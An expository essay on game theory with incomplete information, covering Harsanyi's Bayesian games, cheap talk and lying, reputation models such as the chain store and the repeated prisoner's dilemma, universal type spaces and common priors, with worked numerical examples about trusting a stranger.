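# Uncertainty about the game itself, and the limits of modelling other agents' deceptions

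## What it means not to know the game you are playing

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each agent's result depends on both its own choices and those of other agents. Much of the theory assumes that the agents know what game they are in, but often they don't. A firm that cuts its prices may know little about its rival's costs, a general may not know how many guns the enemy has, and someone who accepts a stranger's offer may not know whether the stranger intends to pay. Game theorists call this incomplete information. The standard treatment, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1967, represents the missing knowledge as a chance event in a larger game whose rules everyone knows. It is harder to say how far this treatment applies when the other players also reason, lie, and expect their lies to be suspected.

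### Structure, strategy and equilibrium

The structure of a game consists of who the players are, what each of them can do, what each observes before acting, and what each outcome is worth to each of them. A payoff is a number that represents how much an outcome is worth to a player. A strategy is a plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation that could arise. A player's best response is the action that maximises its expected payoff (the probability-weighted average) given what it expects the others to do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others.

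An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows why anyone needs the idea of equilibrium. You have to cross a river that has three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten people who use the second, and cobras kill one in five who use the third. If nobody is after you, the problem is easy because the risks don't change in response to your plan. You take the safe bridge or, if it is a day's hike upstream, weigh the hike against a 10 per cent chance of death.

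Now an armed pursuer is on the far bank, and she will shoot you if and only if she is waiting at the bridge you choose. She will expect you at the safe bridge, so perhaps you should risk the rocks. But she can work that out, which seems to leave the cobras, and she can work that out too. If an argument shows which bridge you should choose, she can use it to decide where to wait.

The way out is to leave the choice to chance, with the right odds. In equilibrium you take the safe bridge about 30 per cent of the time, the rocks 33 per cent and the cobras 37 per cent, while she waits at those bridges 40, 34 and 26 per cent of the time. You then survive in about 60 per cent of cases. She can't lower that figure by changing her odds, and you can't raise it by changing yours. (You cross most often where the cobras are, which looks odd until one sees that she gains least by guarding that bridge,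 since the cobras may do her work for her.)

So "she thinks that I think" does not by itself defeat the theory, but the calculation required both players to know the death rates and what each of them wanted, and to be able to count on the other knowing these things. The usual way to guarantee this is to assume that the structure of the game is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates how this differs from everyone simply knowing, with a class of students who have each learned that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone has heard. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, and that they know she knows. In the river game, if you can't tell whether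 your pursuer has ever heard of the cobras, common knowledge is missing and the percentages above no longer follow.

### What a player may not know

Not knowing the rules of a game is different from not knowing another player's moves. The fugitive doesn't know which bridge the pursuer has picked, but he knows the game completely. Theorists say he has imperfect information, and they had studied that condition at length before anyone made much progress on incomplete information, where players don't know the rules. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, warned readers not to confuse the two, partly because his method turns incomplete information into imperfect information.

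On his account, a player can be ignorant of the rules in three main ways. It may not know what physical result a given combination of actions will produce, how much some player (possibly itself) values that result, or which actions are open to some player. Which of these applies depends partly on how we describe the situation. Suppose an army doesn't know how many guns the enemy has. If we describe the enemy's options as "fire half the guns" or "fire all of them", the army knows the options but not the damage they would do. If we describe them as "fire two hundred guns" or "fire four hundred", the army doesn't know whether the enemy has those options.

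Harsanyi also treats ignorance about what others observe as ignorance about their options. If I don't know whether you have heard some piece of news, I don't know whether you can do one thing if the news is good and another if it is bad.

The remaining unknowns are who the other players are and how they reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) counts who else is involved as part of the game's structure, along with payoffs and available actions. It treats uncertainty about what the others will do and what they are thinking separately. Work since Harsanyi has mostly avoided uncertainty about how players reason by assuming that every player chooses optimally given what it knows and that no player considers that another might not. According to the encyclopedia, this is a convention among researchers, and the formalism doesn't require it.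 But the convention matters a great deal to anyone facing a liar, because they may not know how the liar reasons.

### A stranger offers a deal

Here is a smaller case than the river. A stranger offers you a deal. If you trust him and he is honest, you gain 4. If you trust him and he is a cheat, you lose 6. If you refuse, you get 0. Write *p* for the probability that he is a cheat. Trusting is then worth, on average,

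4(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 4 − 10*p*,

which beats refusing exactly when *p* is below 0.4. At *p* = 0.25 you should trust him and expect to gain 1.5. At *p* = 0.5 you should refuse, since trusting would cost you 1 on average. *Opportunism, Trust and Cooperation* works out a fuller model of one-off dealings between opportunists and others. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does), trust likewise depends on a given probability of meeting a partner who is not an opportunist.

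So far, *p* works like a chance of rain. You list the possible states, give each a probability, and compare the average payoffs of your choices. But suppose *p* is 0.5, the stranger knows your payoffs, and he can say something reassuring before you decide. Should what he says affect your decision?

A stranger's message justifies trusting him if honest strangers send it sufficiently more often than cheats do. Starting from even odds, it brings *p*, the probability that he is a cheat, below 0.4 only if honest strangers send it more than one and a half times as often. But a cheat wants your trust as much as an honest stranger does. If the message worked, every cheat would send it, the two rates would be equal, and *p* would return to 0.5. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe the same difficulty in hiring. A firm has one demanding job and one undemanding job, and asks an applicant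 about her ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and her statement alone settles the matter. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from her statement. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the general result that if the listener has two possible actions and the speaker always prefers the same one, the message is not informative in any equilibrium.

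This assumes that cheats lie whenever lying benefits them, but Farrell and Rabin themselves remark that people seem to lie less than the theory suggests they should. Suppose that half of all cheats are too scrupulous to give the reassurance, while every honest stranger gives it. Then a stranger who reassures you has a one-third chance of being a cheat, and you should trust him. Your decision now depends on how many cheats have scruples, and a cheat without scruples who finds out that you rely on this can exploit you by giving the reassurance.

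Unlike the chance of rain, *p* can depend on how much you stand to lose. Suppose that checking a stranger's references reduces your payoff by 1 and always exposes a cheat, whom you then refuse. Strangers choose whether to cheat, and they gain from cheating if nobody checks but lose if everybody does. Checking saves you a loss of 6 with probability *p*, so you are indifferent about checking when 6*p* = 1. The equilibrium rate of cheating is therefore one in six. If being cheated lost you 60 instead of 6, the rate would be one in sixty. The rate does not depend on how much a successful cheat gains. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) reaches a conclusion of this form about impostors, finding that the equilibrium amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching the mimics and not on the mimics' own preferences.

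### The regress

Even in that calculation, both sides knew the payoffs and the cost of a check. Suppose instead that they don't, so the stranger can't tell how suspicious you are and you can't tell how suspicious he thinks you are.

A cheat who thinks you are trusting will make a plain offer, while one who expects suspicion will bring forged references you didn't ask for. How you should interpret unrequested references therefore depends on how suspicious you think the stranger expected you to be. A cleverer cheat sees that you may take such references as a warning, and leaves them out. Whether he sees this depends on what he believes about your beliefs about him, so you also need to estimate what he believes, and he needs to estimate your estimate.

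Harsanyi called your opinion about the other player's payoffs your first-order expectation, and your opinion about his first-order expectation, which concerns your payoffs, your second-order expectation. The layers continue without end. If each opinion is expressed as probabilities, every layer above the first assigns probabilities to the possible versions of the layer below it. Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason the theory of incomplete information had made so little progress before him. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding Game Theory*, describes the regress as a practical problem, in which a player unsure of another's costs has to ask whether the other knows its own costs and whether the other knows that the player is unsure, and has to choose a new set of probabilities at every step.

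Uncertainty about the weather has only one layer, because the weather has no beliefs about you. The river problem had more layers, but they concerned moves in a game that both players knew, and finding the equilibrium resolved them all at once. With the stranger, the layers concern the game itself, and you can't compute an equilibrium without first specifying the game.

Some philosophers and statisticians deny that a player needs to enter the regress. Robert Stalnaker holds that the acts of other agents are, like natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that, in a game played once, only your opinion about what your opponent will do matters, and that you can average out everything else. The arithmetic is surely correct, since the rule "trust if *p* is below 0.4" doesn't mention anyone's beliefs about anyone else. But the rule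 leaves open where *p* comes from. A forecaster can estimate the chance of rain from past records because forecasts don't affect the weather. Records of how strangers have behaved are a good guide only while strangers have no reason to change their behaviour in response to how people use the records. So the disagreement is about whether a player can reliably estimate what an opponent will do without modelling the opponent's reasoning. That may well be possible with a crowd of indifferent strangers, but it looks much less likely with an opponent who has studied you.

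### Two questions and the evidence for them

Even if a player's uncertainty about the game can always be written into a larger game that includes every layer of belief, the larger game may be of no use to an agent with limited time, memory and knowledge. As Kets (2014) observes in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, the standard framework treats players as if they reasoned to infinite depth, and no actual player does.

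Theorems are the right evidence for the first question. Constructing the larger game proves that it exists, and an impossibility proof shows that no model can have a certain combination of properties. Theorems also bear on the second question. They can establish how much a remote layer of belief can change a decision, or when repeated play will reveal what an opponent is like. But they show only what follows from their assumptions, not whether a given player satisfies them.

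A thought experiment can reveal a case that the assumptions left out, such as an opponent who has lied about the rules. One coherent case is enough to refute a claim that something always works, but it doesn't show how often such cases arise. Simulations do give frequencies, but only for artificial agents in an environment the programmer chose, so readers have to ask how much of the result comes from the programmer's choices.

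What experiments can show about game theory depends on what one takes it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theorists who regard it as a body of mathematics, which no observation could refute, from those who regard it as an account of how people actually reason, which experiments can test. Farrell and Rabin describe a bargaining experiment in which subjects who could talk to each other gained more from trade than a theorem allows for self-interested players with private information. This result doesn't refute the theorem. Farrell and Rabin infer that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie, which would mean that one of the theorem's assumptions was false of these subjects.

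Laboratory experiments on incomplete information are limited because the experimenter normally explains the rules to the subjects, who normally believe the explanation. A subject may not know a partner's payoffs but still know exactly which payoffs are possible and how likely each one is. The person with the stranger at the door has not been given this information.

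## Harsanyi's construction: uncertainty as a first move by chance

When Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published their textbook *Games and Decisions* in 1957, game theory dealt almost entirely with players who know the rules. Ten years later Harsanyi still regarded this as a major defect. Players who are unsure of the rules were hard to model because each has beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on without end, and the number of beliefs at each layer grows quickly with the number of players. In a five-player game, each player needs four opinions about the others' payoffs, sixteen about the others' opinions, and sixty-four at the next layer. Robert Aumann had shown how to define such layers of probabilities properly, but Harsanyi expected any model built from them to be extremely cumbersome.

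Harsanyi proposed that the modeller write down a single probability distribution instead of building the layers one at a time. Anyone who wants a particular layer can calculate it from that distribution.

### One table for every layer

Harsanyi's example is a price war between two firms. Neither firm knows the other's costs or financial resources, or how much the other knows about it. In his model, four chance events happen before either firm sets a price. Two determine each firm's costs and resources, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees only the two outcomes that concern itself, but both know the odds of every combination.

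What a firm sees in this way is its type, meaning a full description of its private information, including its beliefs as well as its payoffs. To see why beliefs belong in the description, go back to the stranger who offers you a deal. Suppose a friend may or may not have warned you about him. He is either a cheat or honest, you are either warned or unwarned, and the probabilities are these:

| | You are warned | You are unwarned |
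|---|---|---|
| He is a cheat | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| He is honest | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If you are warned, you think he is a cheat with probability 0.3/0.4, or three-quarters. If you are unwarned, you put it at 0.2/0.6, or one-third. A cheat thinks you are warned with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, while an honest stranger puts it at 0.2. So a cheat believes there is a 60 per cent chance that you think him three-quarters likely to be a cheat, and a 40 per cent chance that you think him one-third likely. You can work out your beliefs about his beliefs in the same way, and add as many layers as you like, without adding a number to the table. Siniscalchi (2007) points out in *Epistemic Game Theory* that Harsanyi was explicit that types were not only for beliefs about payoffs, and that their real strength is how easily they represent beliefs about beliefs.

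### The definition

In the larger game, chance first picks a type for every player, using odds they all know. Each player then learns only its own type and chooses an action. Payoffs depend on the players' actions and may also depend on their types. The players now know the rules of the game, but each has seen only part of the outcome of the chance move.

Endriss (2024), in *Bayesian Games*, gives the modern definition. A Bayesian game consists of

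- a set of players, 1 to *n*;
- for each player *i*, a set *Aᵢ* of actions;
- for each player *i*, a set *Θᵢ* of possible types;
- a common prior *P*, which gives a probability to every combination of types;
- for each player *i*, a payoff function *uᵢ*, which gives a number for every combination of actions and types.

Write *θᵢ* for player *i*'s type and *θ₋ᵢ* for the types of everyone else. A player who learns its own type believes that the others have types *θ₋ᵢ* with probability

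*P*(*θ₋ᵢ* | *θᵢ*) = *P*(*θᵢ*, *θ₋ᵢ*) / *P*(*θᵢ*),

which is the division we carried out on the table above.

A strategy is now a plan that specifies an action for every type the player might have had. A set of strategies is a Bayesian equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every type *θᵢ* that has positive probability, the planned action is the choice of *aᵢ* that maximises

Σ *P*(*θ₋ᵢ* | *θᵢ*) · *uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, the others' planned actions; *θᵢ*, *θ₋ᵢ*),

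where the sum runs over all combinations of the others' types. A plan may also mix actions at random. If the players, actions and types are finite in number, an equilibrium always exists. To prove it, Endriss treats each complete plan as a single action in an ordinary game and applies John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium.

A player who knows its own type still needs a plan for its other possible types, as one of Endriss's examples shows. You are thinking of fighting someone who may be weak or strong. She knows which she is, and you don't. If you attack, you gain 2 if she doesn't fight back and lose 2 if she is strong and fights back. If you hold off and she attacks, you lose 1. Given her payoffs, her best response to an attack is to fight if strong and give way if weak. Let *w* be the probability that she is weak. Against that plan, your expected payoff is 2*w* −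 2(1 − *w*) from attacking and −(1 − *w*) from holding off, so you should attack if *w* is above one-third. (Below one-third you hold off in equilibrium, and she attacks whatever her type.) Even if she is in fact weak, she can't predict what you will do without considering what she would have done if she were strong, because you have to consider it.

Harsanyi calls the larger game equivalent to the original if both have the same moves, types and payoffs, and if each player's actual beliefs match what the player would calculate from the prior after learning its type. He then postulates that a player will behave identically in both games, because a player who handles uncertainty by assigning probabilities will use a personal probability of 0.3 exactly as it would use a known chance of 0.3. This seems right for such a player, but it leaves out anyone who treats the two differently.

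The players' beliefs cannot always be derived from a single prior distribution, and theorists still dispute whether one should expect them to be. Harsanyi proved in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* that when such a prior exists, it is essentially unique.

Harsanyi acknowledged that the story about chance is a fiction, since nobody starts out without costs or opinions and then receives them by lottery. Reinhard Selten suggested a version to him that avoids this. Each possible type is a separate player who knows its type from the start, and a lottery then picks which players take part. This version requires many imaginary players, whom Maschler (1997), in *Games of Incomplete Information*, calls agents. The two versions are essentially equivalent for Harsanyi's purposes, but Selten's can be set up even when no common prior exists.

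### Moves that may not be available

The definition above includes uncertainty about payoffs and types, but everyone knows the list of actions. That looks like a serious gap.

Harsanyi treats uncertainty about which moves a player has as uncertainty about the player's payoffs. If you don't know whether a stranger can forge a reference, you can write a game in which every stranger can, but for some types forging brings an enormous loss whatever else happens. Those types will never forge one, so for your purposes they are the same as strangers who can't. In Endriss's example, Rowena is unsure whether Colin has a certain move. She assumes that he does, and allows for the possibility that every outcome involving it is worth −100 to him, when his other payoffs lie between 2 and 8.

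The list of actions must therefore be broad enough from the start, so Harsanyi includes every action that any player thinks could conceivably be available to the player in question. The list still omits any action that nobody has thought of, and no choice of payoffs can add it.

The claim that "those types will never do it" also assumes, less obviously, that they care about their payoffs. Suppose you think one stranger in twenty ignores his payoffs. In your model, such a stranger can produce a forgery even if he really has no means of making one, so you will guard against forgeries that could not occur. A similar problem arises if the stranger does care about his payoffs but believes you doubt it, because he will then expect you to take those precautions.

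Stuart and Hu examined this problem in *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation* (2001). They observe that the trick appears to need rational players, and perhaps also common belief in rationality, which means that everyone believes everyone is rational, believes that everyone believes it, and so on. This is awkward for researchers who want to study players who are irrational or suspect each other of being so. Stuart and Hu show that without common belief in rationality, the implications of irrationality in the original game need not carry over to the transformed one. Assigning payoffs of −100 is therefore not enough when players may be irrational, but the implications can be preserved by using the framework of *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*. In that paper, Aumann and Adam Brandenburger define a type by the action it takes as well as its payoffs and beliefs, which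 makes it possible to describe a type that acts against its own interests.

### The stranger's message

To finish the trust example, we keep the same payoffs: you gain 4 if you trust an honest stranger, lose 6 if you trust a cheat and get 0 if you refuse. Half of all strangers are still cheats. We ignore the friend's warning here, so you have only one type. The stranger can send you a reassuring message, perhaps a reference. An honest stranger loses nothing by sending it, but a cheat has to forge it and loses 1 by doing so. A cheat gains 5 if you trust him. Honest strangers also gain from your trust, but the amount won't matter.

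Chance first determines whether the stranger is honest. He learns the result and either sends the message or keeps quiet, and you then trust him or refuse. His plan covers what he would do as a cheat and as an honest man, while yours covers what you will do after a message and after silence.

Suppose honest strangers always send the message. In equilibrium, cheats must then send it only some of the time. If cheats always sent it, you would learn nothing from the message, the chance of a cheat would stay at 0.5, and you would refuse. But a cheat who expects a refusal won't spend 1 on a forgery. If cheats never sent it, the message would prove honesty and you would always trust it, so a cheat could spend 1 to gain 5. Cheats will vary their choice only if sending and not sending are worth the same to them.

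Let *q* be the probability that a cheat sends the message. After you receive it, the chance that you are facing a cheat is

0.5*q* / (0.5*q* + 0.5) = *q* / (1 + *q*).

If this were above 0.4 you would always refuse, and if it were below 0.4 you would always trust. Neither can be an equilibrium, as we have just seen, so it equals 0.4, which gives *q* = 2/3. You are then indifferent, so you can trust with some probability *t*. A cheat who sends the message gets 5*t* − 1. One who keeps quiet gets 0, because only cheats keep quiet and you refuse anyone who does. These are equal when *t* = 0.2. Honest strangers prefer to send the message, because it is free for them and you trust it one time in five, so nobody wants to change plans.

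Of thirty strangers, fifteen are honest and send the message, ten are cheats who send it, and five are cheats who don't. You receive twenty-five messages and trust five of them, on average three from honest strangers and two from cheats. You gain a total of 12 from the three honest strangers and lose a total of 12 to the two cheats. You do no better than if you had refused everyone, and the cheats also come out at zero, so only the honest strangers gain from being able to send the message.

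A lie is just another move in this game. You know that two cheats in three will lie to you, so when you hear the message, you correctly put the chance that it is a lie at 40 per cent. The stranger's private information remains private, but he can't give you a false belief about how often messages like his are true.

The game has a second equilibrium, in which nobody sends a message and you would refuse if you received one. An honest stranger then has no reason to send one, and since no messages arrive, your distrust of them is never tested. One can object that a message would more plausibly come from an honest stranger, who loses nothing by trying, but this is an extra principle for choosing between equilibria and doesn't follow from the definition of equilibrium.

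### A small chance of an unusual opponent

In the trust example, half of all strangers were honest, so it isn't surprising that cheats imitated them. In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in related papers that players can spend most of a long game imitating another type even when that type is very rare.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, begin with Selten's puzzle about a chain store. The store has a monopoly in each of many towns, and in one town after another a rival decides whether to enter. A rival who stays out gets 0. A rival who enters gains ½ if the store gives way and loses ½ if it starts a price war. The store loses 1 in a price war, gets 0 if it gives way, and gets more than 1 if the rival stays out.

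In the last town, the store has no later rivals to frighten off, so it will give way and the rival will enter. Since nothing can change that outcome, a price war in the second-to-last town is also pointless, and the rival there will enter too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the store never fights, even though it seems obvious that it should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

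Kreps and Wilson then add a 10 per cent chance that the store is of a "strong" type, which prefers fighting to giving way. The store knows whether it is strong or of the ordinary, "weak" type, but its rivals don't. In the equilibrium they describe, all rivals stay out until only three towns remain, so in a chain of a hundred towns, ninety-seven rivals stay out even though the store is probably weak. If one did enter early, even a weak store would fight, because giving way would reveal that it was weak and it would earn nothing from then on.

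Near the end, the weak store starts to randomise, as the cheat did with his forged reference. When the first rival enters, with three towns left, a weak store fights with probability one-third. If it fights, the next rival raises his estimate that it is strong from 10 per cent to 25 per cent, just enough to make him indifferent between entering and staying out. Kreps and Wilson's general formula for the weak store's behaviour has the same form as the calculation that gave two-thirds for the cheat.

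Making the strong type rarer doesn't do much to restore Selten's argument. By the same formulas, if the chance of a strong store is one in a thousand, rivals still stay out of all but the last nine towns.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result from a different kind of uncertainty. In their model, the rivals think there is a small chance that the store follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. As this chance shrinks towards zero, price wars become rarer, but the probability that the threat of one deters a rival does not shrink to zero. They trace Selten's conclusion to the assumption of common knowledge that giving way is the store's best reply to entry.

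*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) applies the idea to cooperation. Two players, Row and Column, play a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. Each gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets more than 1 (say 1.5) and the other gets less than 0 (say −1). If the players reason back from the last round, as with the chain store, both cheat in every round.

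Now suppose there is a small probability that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying Column's previous move. A rational Row who departs from tit-for-tat reveals that he is rational, and both players cheat from then on, so he gains at most 1.5. If many rounds remain, he can expect more by continuing to play tit-for-tat. With a 10 per cent chance of a tit-for-tat player, Kreps and colleagues' bound implies that a rational Row plays tit-for-tat whenever more than 72 rounds remain. They note that their bounds are loose, so he may well keep playing it with fewer rounds left. The number of rounds in which either player cheats also has an upper limit, which depends on the probability of tit-for-tat but not on the length of the game.

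The pretence can sustain cooperation even when it fools nobody. In one variant, Column knows that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row still imitates a tit-for-tat player in the hope of fooling Column, and Column pretends to be fooled because he benefits from cooperation too. In another variant, Row knows that Column knows, and Column is unsure only whether Row knows this. They still cooperate until near the end, and Kreps and colleagues note that one could keep adding layers forever.

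Andreoni and Miller tested this model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and report that it appears to predict behaviour well. Their result gives some support to the pattern of early cooperation and late cheating, though people could produce the same pattern without reasoning as the model's players do.

### What the modeller supplies

The results of each of these games depend heavily on which types the modeller chose to include. Kreps and colleagues also replaced the tit-for-tat player with one who enjoys mutual cooperation. If only one player's payoffs per round are uncertain, this kind of uncertainty never produces cooperation. If both players' payoffs are uncertain, some equilibria have cooperation until the last few rounds, but others have none. So we can't predict behaviour from a small chance of an unusual type unless we know what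 that type is like, and a player facing a real opponent isn't given a list of possible types.

The modeller also supplies the prior. In the trust example, we assumed that half of all strangers are cheats. By the same calculation, you would still trust a message one time in five if the share were 41 per cent, but every time if it were 39 per cent. Few people could say whether the share of cheats among the strangers they meet is above or below 40 per cent.

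Finally, the list and the prior have to be common knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that their model treats the exact size of the rivals' small doubts about the store as common knowledge, along with the possible payoffs and their distributions. Common knowledge of the game's length also matters. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible, even without unusual types.

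To see what this assumption does in the trust example, suppose that half of all cheats are practised forgers, who can send the message for nothing and always do. If everyone knows about them, the other cheats send it one-third of the time instead of two-thirds, and the chance that a message comes from a cheat stays at 40 per cent. If only the practised forgers know they exist, the other cheats still send the message two-thirds of the time. Five cheats in six then send it, and the chance that a message comes from a cheat rises to 5/11, or about 45 per cent. You lose about 0.55 on average each time you trust a message, while believing that you break even.

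Harsanyi's formal treatment allows for this possibility. He sets up the game from one player's standpoint and treats as known to everyone whatever that player thinks everyone knows. The larger game is equivalent to the real situation for that player, but it is equivalent for the others only if they would have written down the same payoffs and probabilities. A stranger who means to cheat you may have written down different ones.

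## Existence proofs: whether one model can hold every layer of belief

Harsanyi's table of probabilities generates beliefs at every layer: beliefs about the facts, beliefs about the other player's beliefs, and so on without end. It is less obvious that, for every such sequence of beliefs, there is a model in which some type holds exactly those beliefs. Harsanyi assumed that there is. If he had been wrong, some players would have had beliefs that no table could represent, however large.

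Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved him right in 1985, under fairly mild mathematical conditions. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave another proof in 1993. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (Oyama, 2015) sets out that proof step by step for two players.

### Building the layers

The proof starts from a fixed set of possible facts, Θ. In the example of the stranger at the door, Θ has two members, "he is a cheat" and "he is honest". Your first-layer belief is a probability distribution over Θ, which here you can specify with one number, the chance that he is a cheat. In the earlier table, that chance is three-quarters if a friend has warned you.

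Your second-layer belief is a distribution over pairs, each made up of a fact and a first-layer belief that the stranger might hold. It has to cover pairs because separate distributions over the facts and over his beliefs would not show how the two are related. For example, you could think there is a 75 per cent chance that he is a cheat and a 75 per cent chance that he believes he is one, without having settled whether you expect him to be right about himself.

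Write Δ(*X*) for the set of all probability distributions over a set *X*. The players can then have beliefs about

*X*₀ = Θ,

*X*₁ = *X*₀ × Δ(*X*₀),

*X*₂ = *X*₁ × Δ(*X*₁),

and so on, where × means taking one element from each side. A belief hierarchy is a sequence (*δ*₁, *δ*₂, *δ*₃, …) in which each *δ*ₖ is a distribution over *X*ₖ₋₁. If you have been warned, your *δ*₂ gives three-quarters to "he is a cheat and sure of it" and one-quarter to "he is honest and sure of it". Your *δ*₃ gives the same three-quarters to a longer description: he is a cheat, is sure of it, and sees a 60 per cent chance that you put cheating at three-quarters.

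Each layer covers everything the layer below covers and adds something, so the layers have to agree where they overlap. If you ignore what *δ*₃ adds, you should get *δ*₂ back. A hierarchy is coherent if this holds at every layer. For example, someone's beliefs are incoherent if their first layer puts cheating at three-quarters but their second-layer probabilities for it add up to one-half.

A coherent hierarchy gives you beliefs about any finite number of the stranger's layers, but in a Bayesian game you need a belief about his type, which is the whole infinite sequence. You can get this belief from Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a standard result in probability. Suppose you state odds for the first toss of a coin, the first two tosses, the first three and so on, and these odds never conflict. Then exactly one probability distribution over infinite sequences of tosses agrees with all of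 them. Likewise, each coherent hierarchy corresponds to exactly one distribution over the facts and the other player's entire hierarchy.

That distribution might still allow for the other player being incoherent. The proof therefore keeps only those hierarchies in which you are certain that the other player is coherent, certain that he is certain that you are, and so on. Call the remaining set *T*\*. Then

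*T*\* ≅ Δ(Θ × *T*\*),

where ≅ means that the two sides match one to one and that small changes on either side correspond to small changes on the other. Every type in *T*\* is a belief about the facts and the other player's type, and every such belief is a type in *T*\*. There is no further layer to add.

### What the universal space contains

Theorists call *T*\* the universal type space because it contains every other type space that meets the proof's conditions. Oyama shows that each of these spaces fits inside *T*\* as a belief-closed part, meaning every type in that part is certain that the other player's type is also in it. The earlier table describes a very small part of this kind, with two types for you and two for the stranger.

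*T*\* also includes players who doubt the table itself. If you suspect that the stranger has different probabilities in mind, you are a different type, which *T*\* already contains. *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*, by Brandenburger and Dekel, discusses in what sense the structure of a model can be common knowledge. Assuming that everyone knows *T*\* rules out no coherent beliefs about the listed facts, whereas assuming that everyone knows the two-by-two table rules out nearly all of them. In *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, Morris (2018) reserves the term "incomplete information" for analyses with no assumptions of common knowledge. When the players commonly know the structure of their environment, he calls their information complete but imperfect. By that standard, the players in most of the examples so far have had complete information, because they all knew the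 table.

The proof requires Θ to be a Polish space, meaning that it has a notion of distance, has no missing limit points, and contains a countable set whose points come arbitrarily close to all the others. Finite sets and the real line both qualify, so this condition seldom matters in applications. The proof also requires beliefs to be ordinary probabilities. Epstein and Wang (1996), in *"Beliefs about Beliefs" without Probabilities*, build a similar space from hierarchies of preferences instead. Their construction covers people who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones, whom Harsanyi's argument for the larger game had left out. For models of knowledge, *The hierarchical approach to modeling knowledge and common knowledge* (1999) finds that whether a countable sequence of layers is enough may depend on how rich the underlying states are. A later theorem by Brandenburger and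 Jerome Keisler shows that no model can contain every belief that players could express in a sufficiently rich language.

Θ is also fixed before the construction starts. *T*\* contains every layer of belief about the listed facts and nothing about any others.

### When one prior fits everybody's beliefs

The construction doesn't require a common prior, and the two-by-two table shows how restrictive a common prior is. Under the table's common prior, your odds that the stranger is a cheat are 3 if you are warned and 1/2 if you aren't, so the warning multiplies them by 6. His odds that you are warned are 1.5 if he is a cheat and 0.25 if he is honest, so being a cheat also multiplies them by 6. The multipliers have to match because both come from the same four entries in the table: (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.1) = 6.

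Suppose that a cheat thinks you are warned with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6, and nothing else changes. The stranger's multiplier is now about 9.3 while yours is still 6, so no single table produces all four beliefs. Each player remains perfectly coherent. But they would now both accept the following bet, in which whatever you gain the stranger loses:

| | You are warned | You are unwarned |
|---|---|---|
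| He is a cheat | you lose 4 | you gain 9 |
| He is honest | you gain 14 | you lose 4 |

You expect to gain 0.5 if warned and about 0.33 if unwarned. The stranger expects to gain 0.1 if he is a cheat and 0.4 if he is honest. Both players want the bet whatever their type, although it only moves money between them. This can't happen with a common prior, because averaging each player's expected gains over the prior gives the value of the bet to that player, and the two values must add up to zero. Conversely, if no such bet exists in a finite model, some common prior fits the players' beliefs.

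In larger models, beliefs must satisfy more equations to fit a common prior. If one player has *m* types and the other has *n*, their beliefs contain *m*(*n* − 1) + *n*(*m* − 1) free numbers, while a common prior contains only *mn* − 1. The difference is (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1), so with ten types each, the beliefs must satisfy 81 separate equations. This is one way to understand a textbook remark by Michael Maschler, Eilon Solan and Zamir, quoted in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025), that consistent situations have measure zero among belief spaces. They call beliefs consistent if they fit a common prior, so the remark means that if one picked the numbers at random, the chance of a consistent set would be zero.

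People don't pick their beliefs at random. Two players who learned from the same records might satisfy all 81 equations, so the remark shows that consistency needs an explanation but leaves open whether there is one. The exception is when one player has only one type. There are then no equations to satisfy, and that player's beliefs can always serve as the common prior.

### Whether players should share a prior

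Harsanyi and Aumann favoured the view that differences in belief should come from differences in information. On this view, if you and the stranger had seen the same evidence all your lives, any difference between your probabilities would be a mistake by one of you. In Hanson's (2006) summary of Aumann's version of the argument, rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, so common knowledge of rationality implies common priors.

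There is also a practical argument for assuming a common prior. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, observe that models with different priors place almost no restrictions on how the agents' beliefs relate to each other. A theorist who can choose each player's prior freely can explain a great deal after the fact. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* replies that dropping the assumption does not make every outcome possible. In any case, a theorist's practical reason to write models with a common prior is no reason for you to think that the stranger at your door shares yours.

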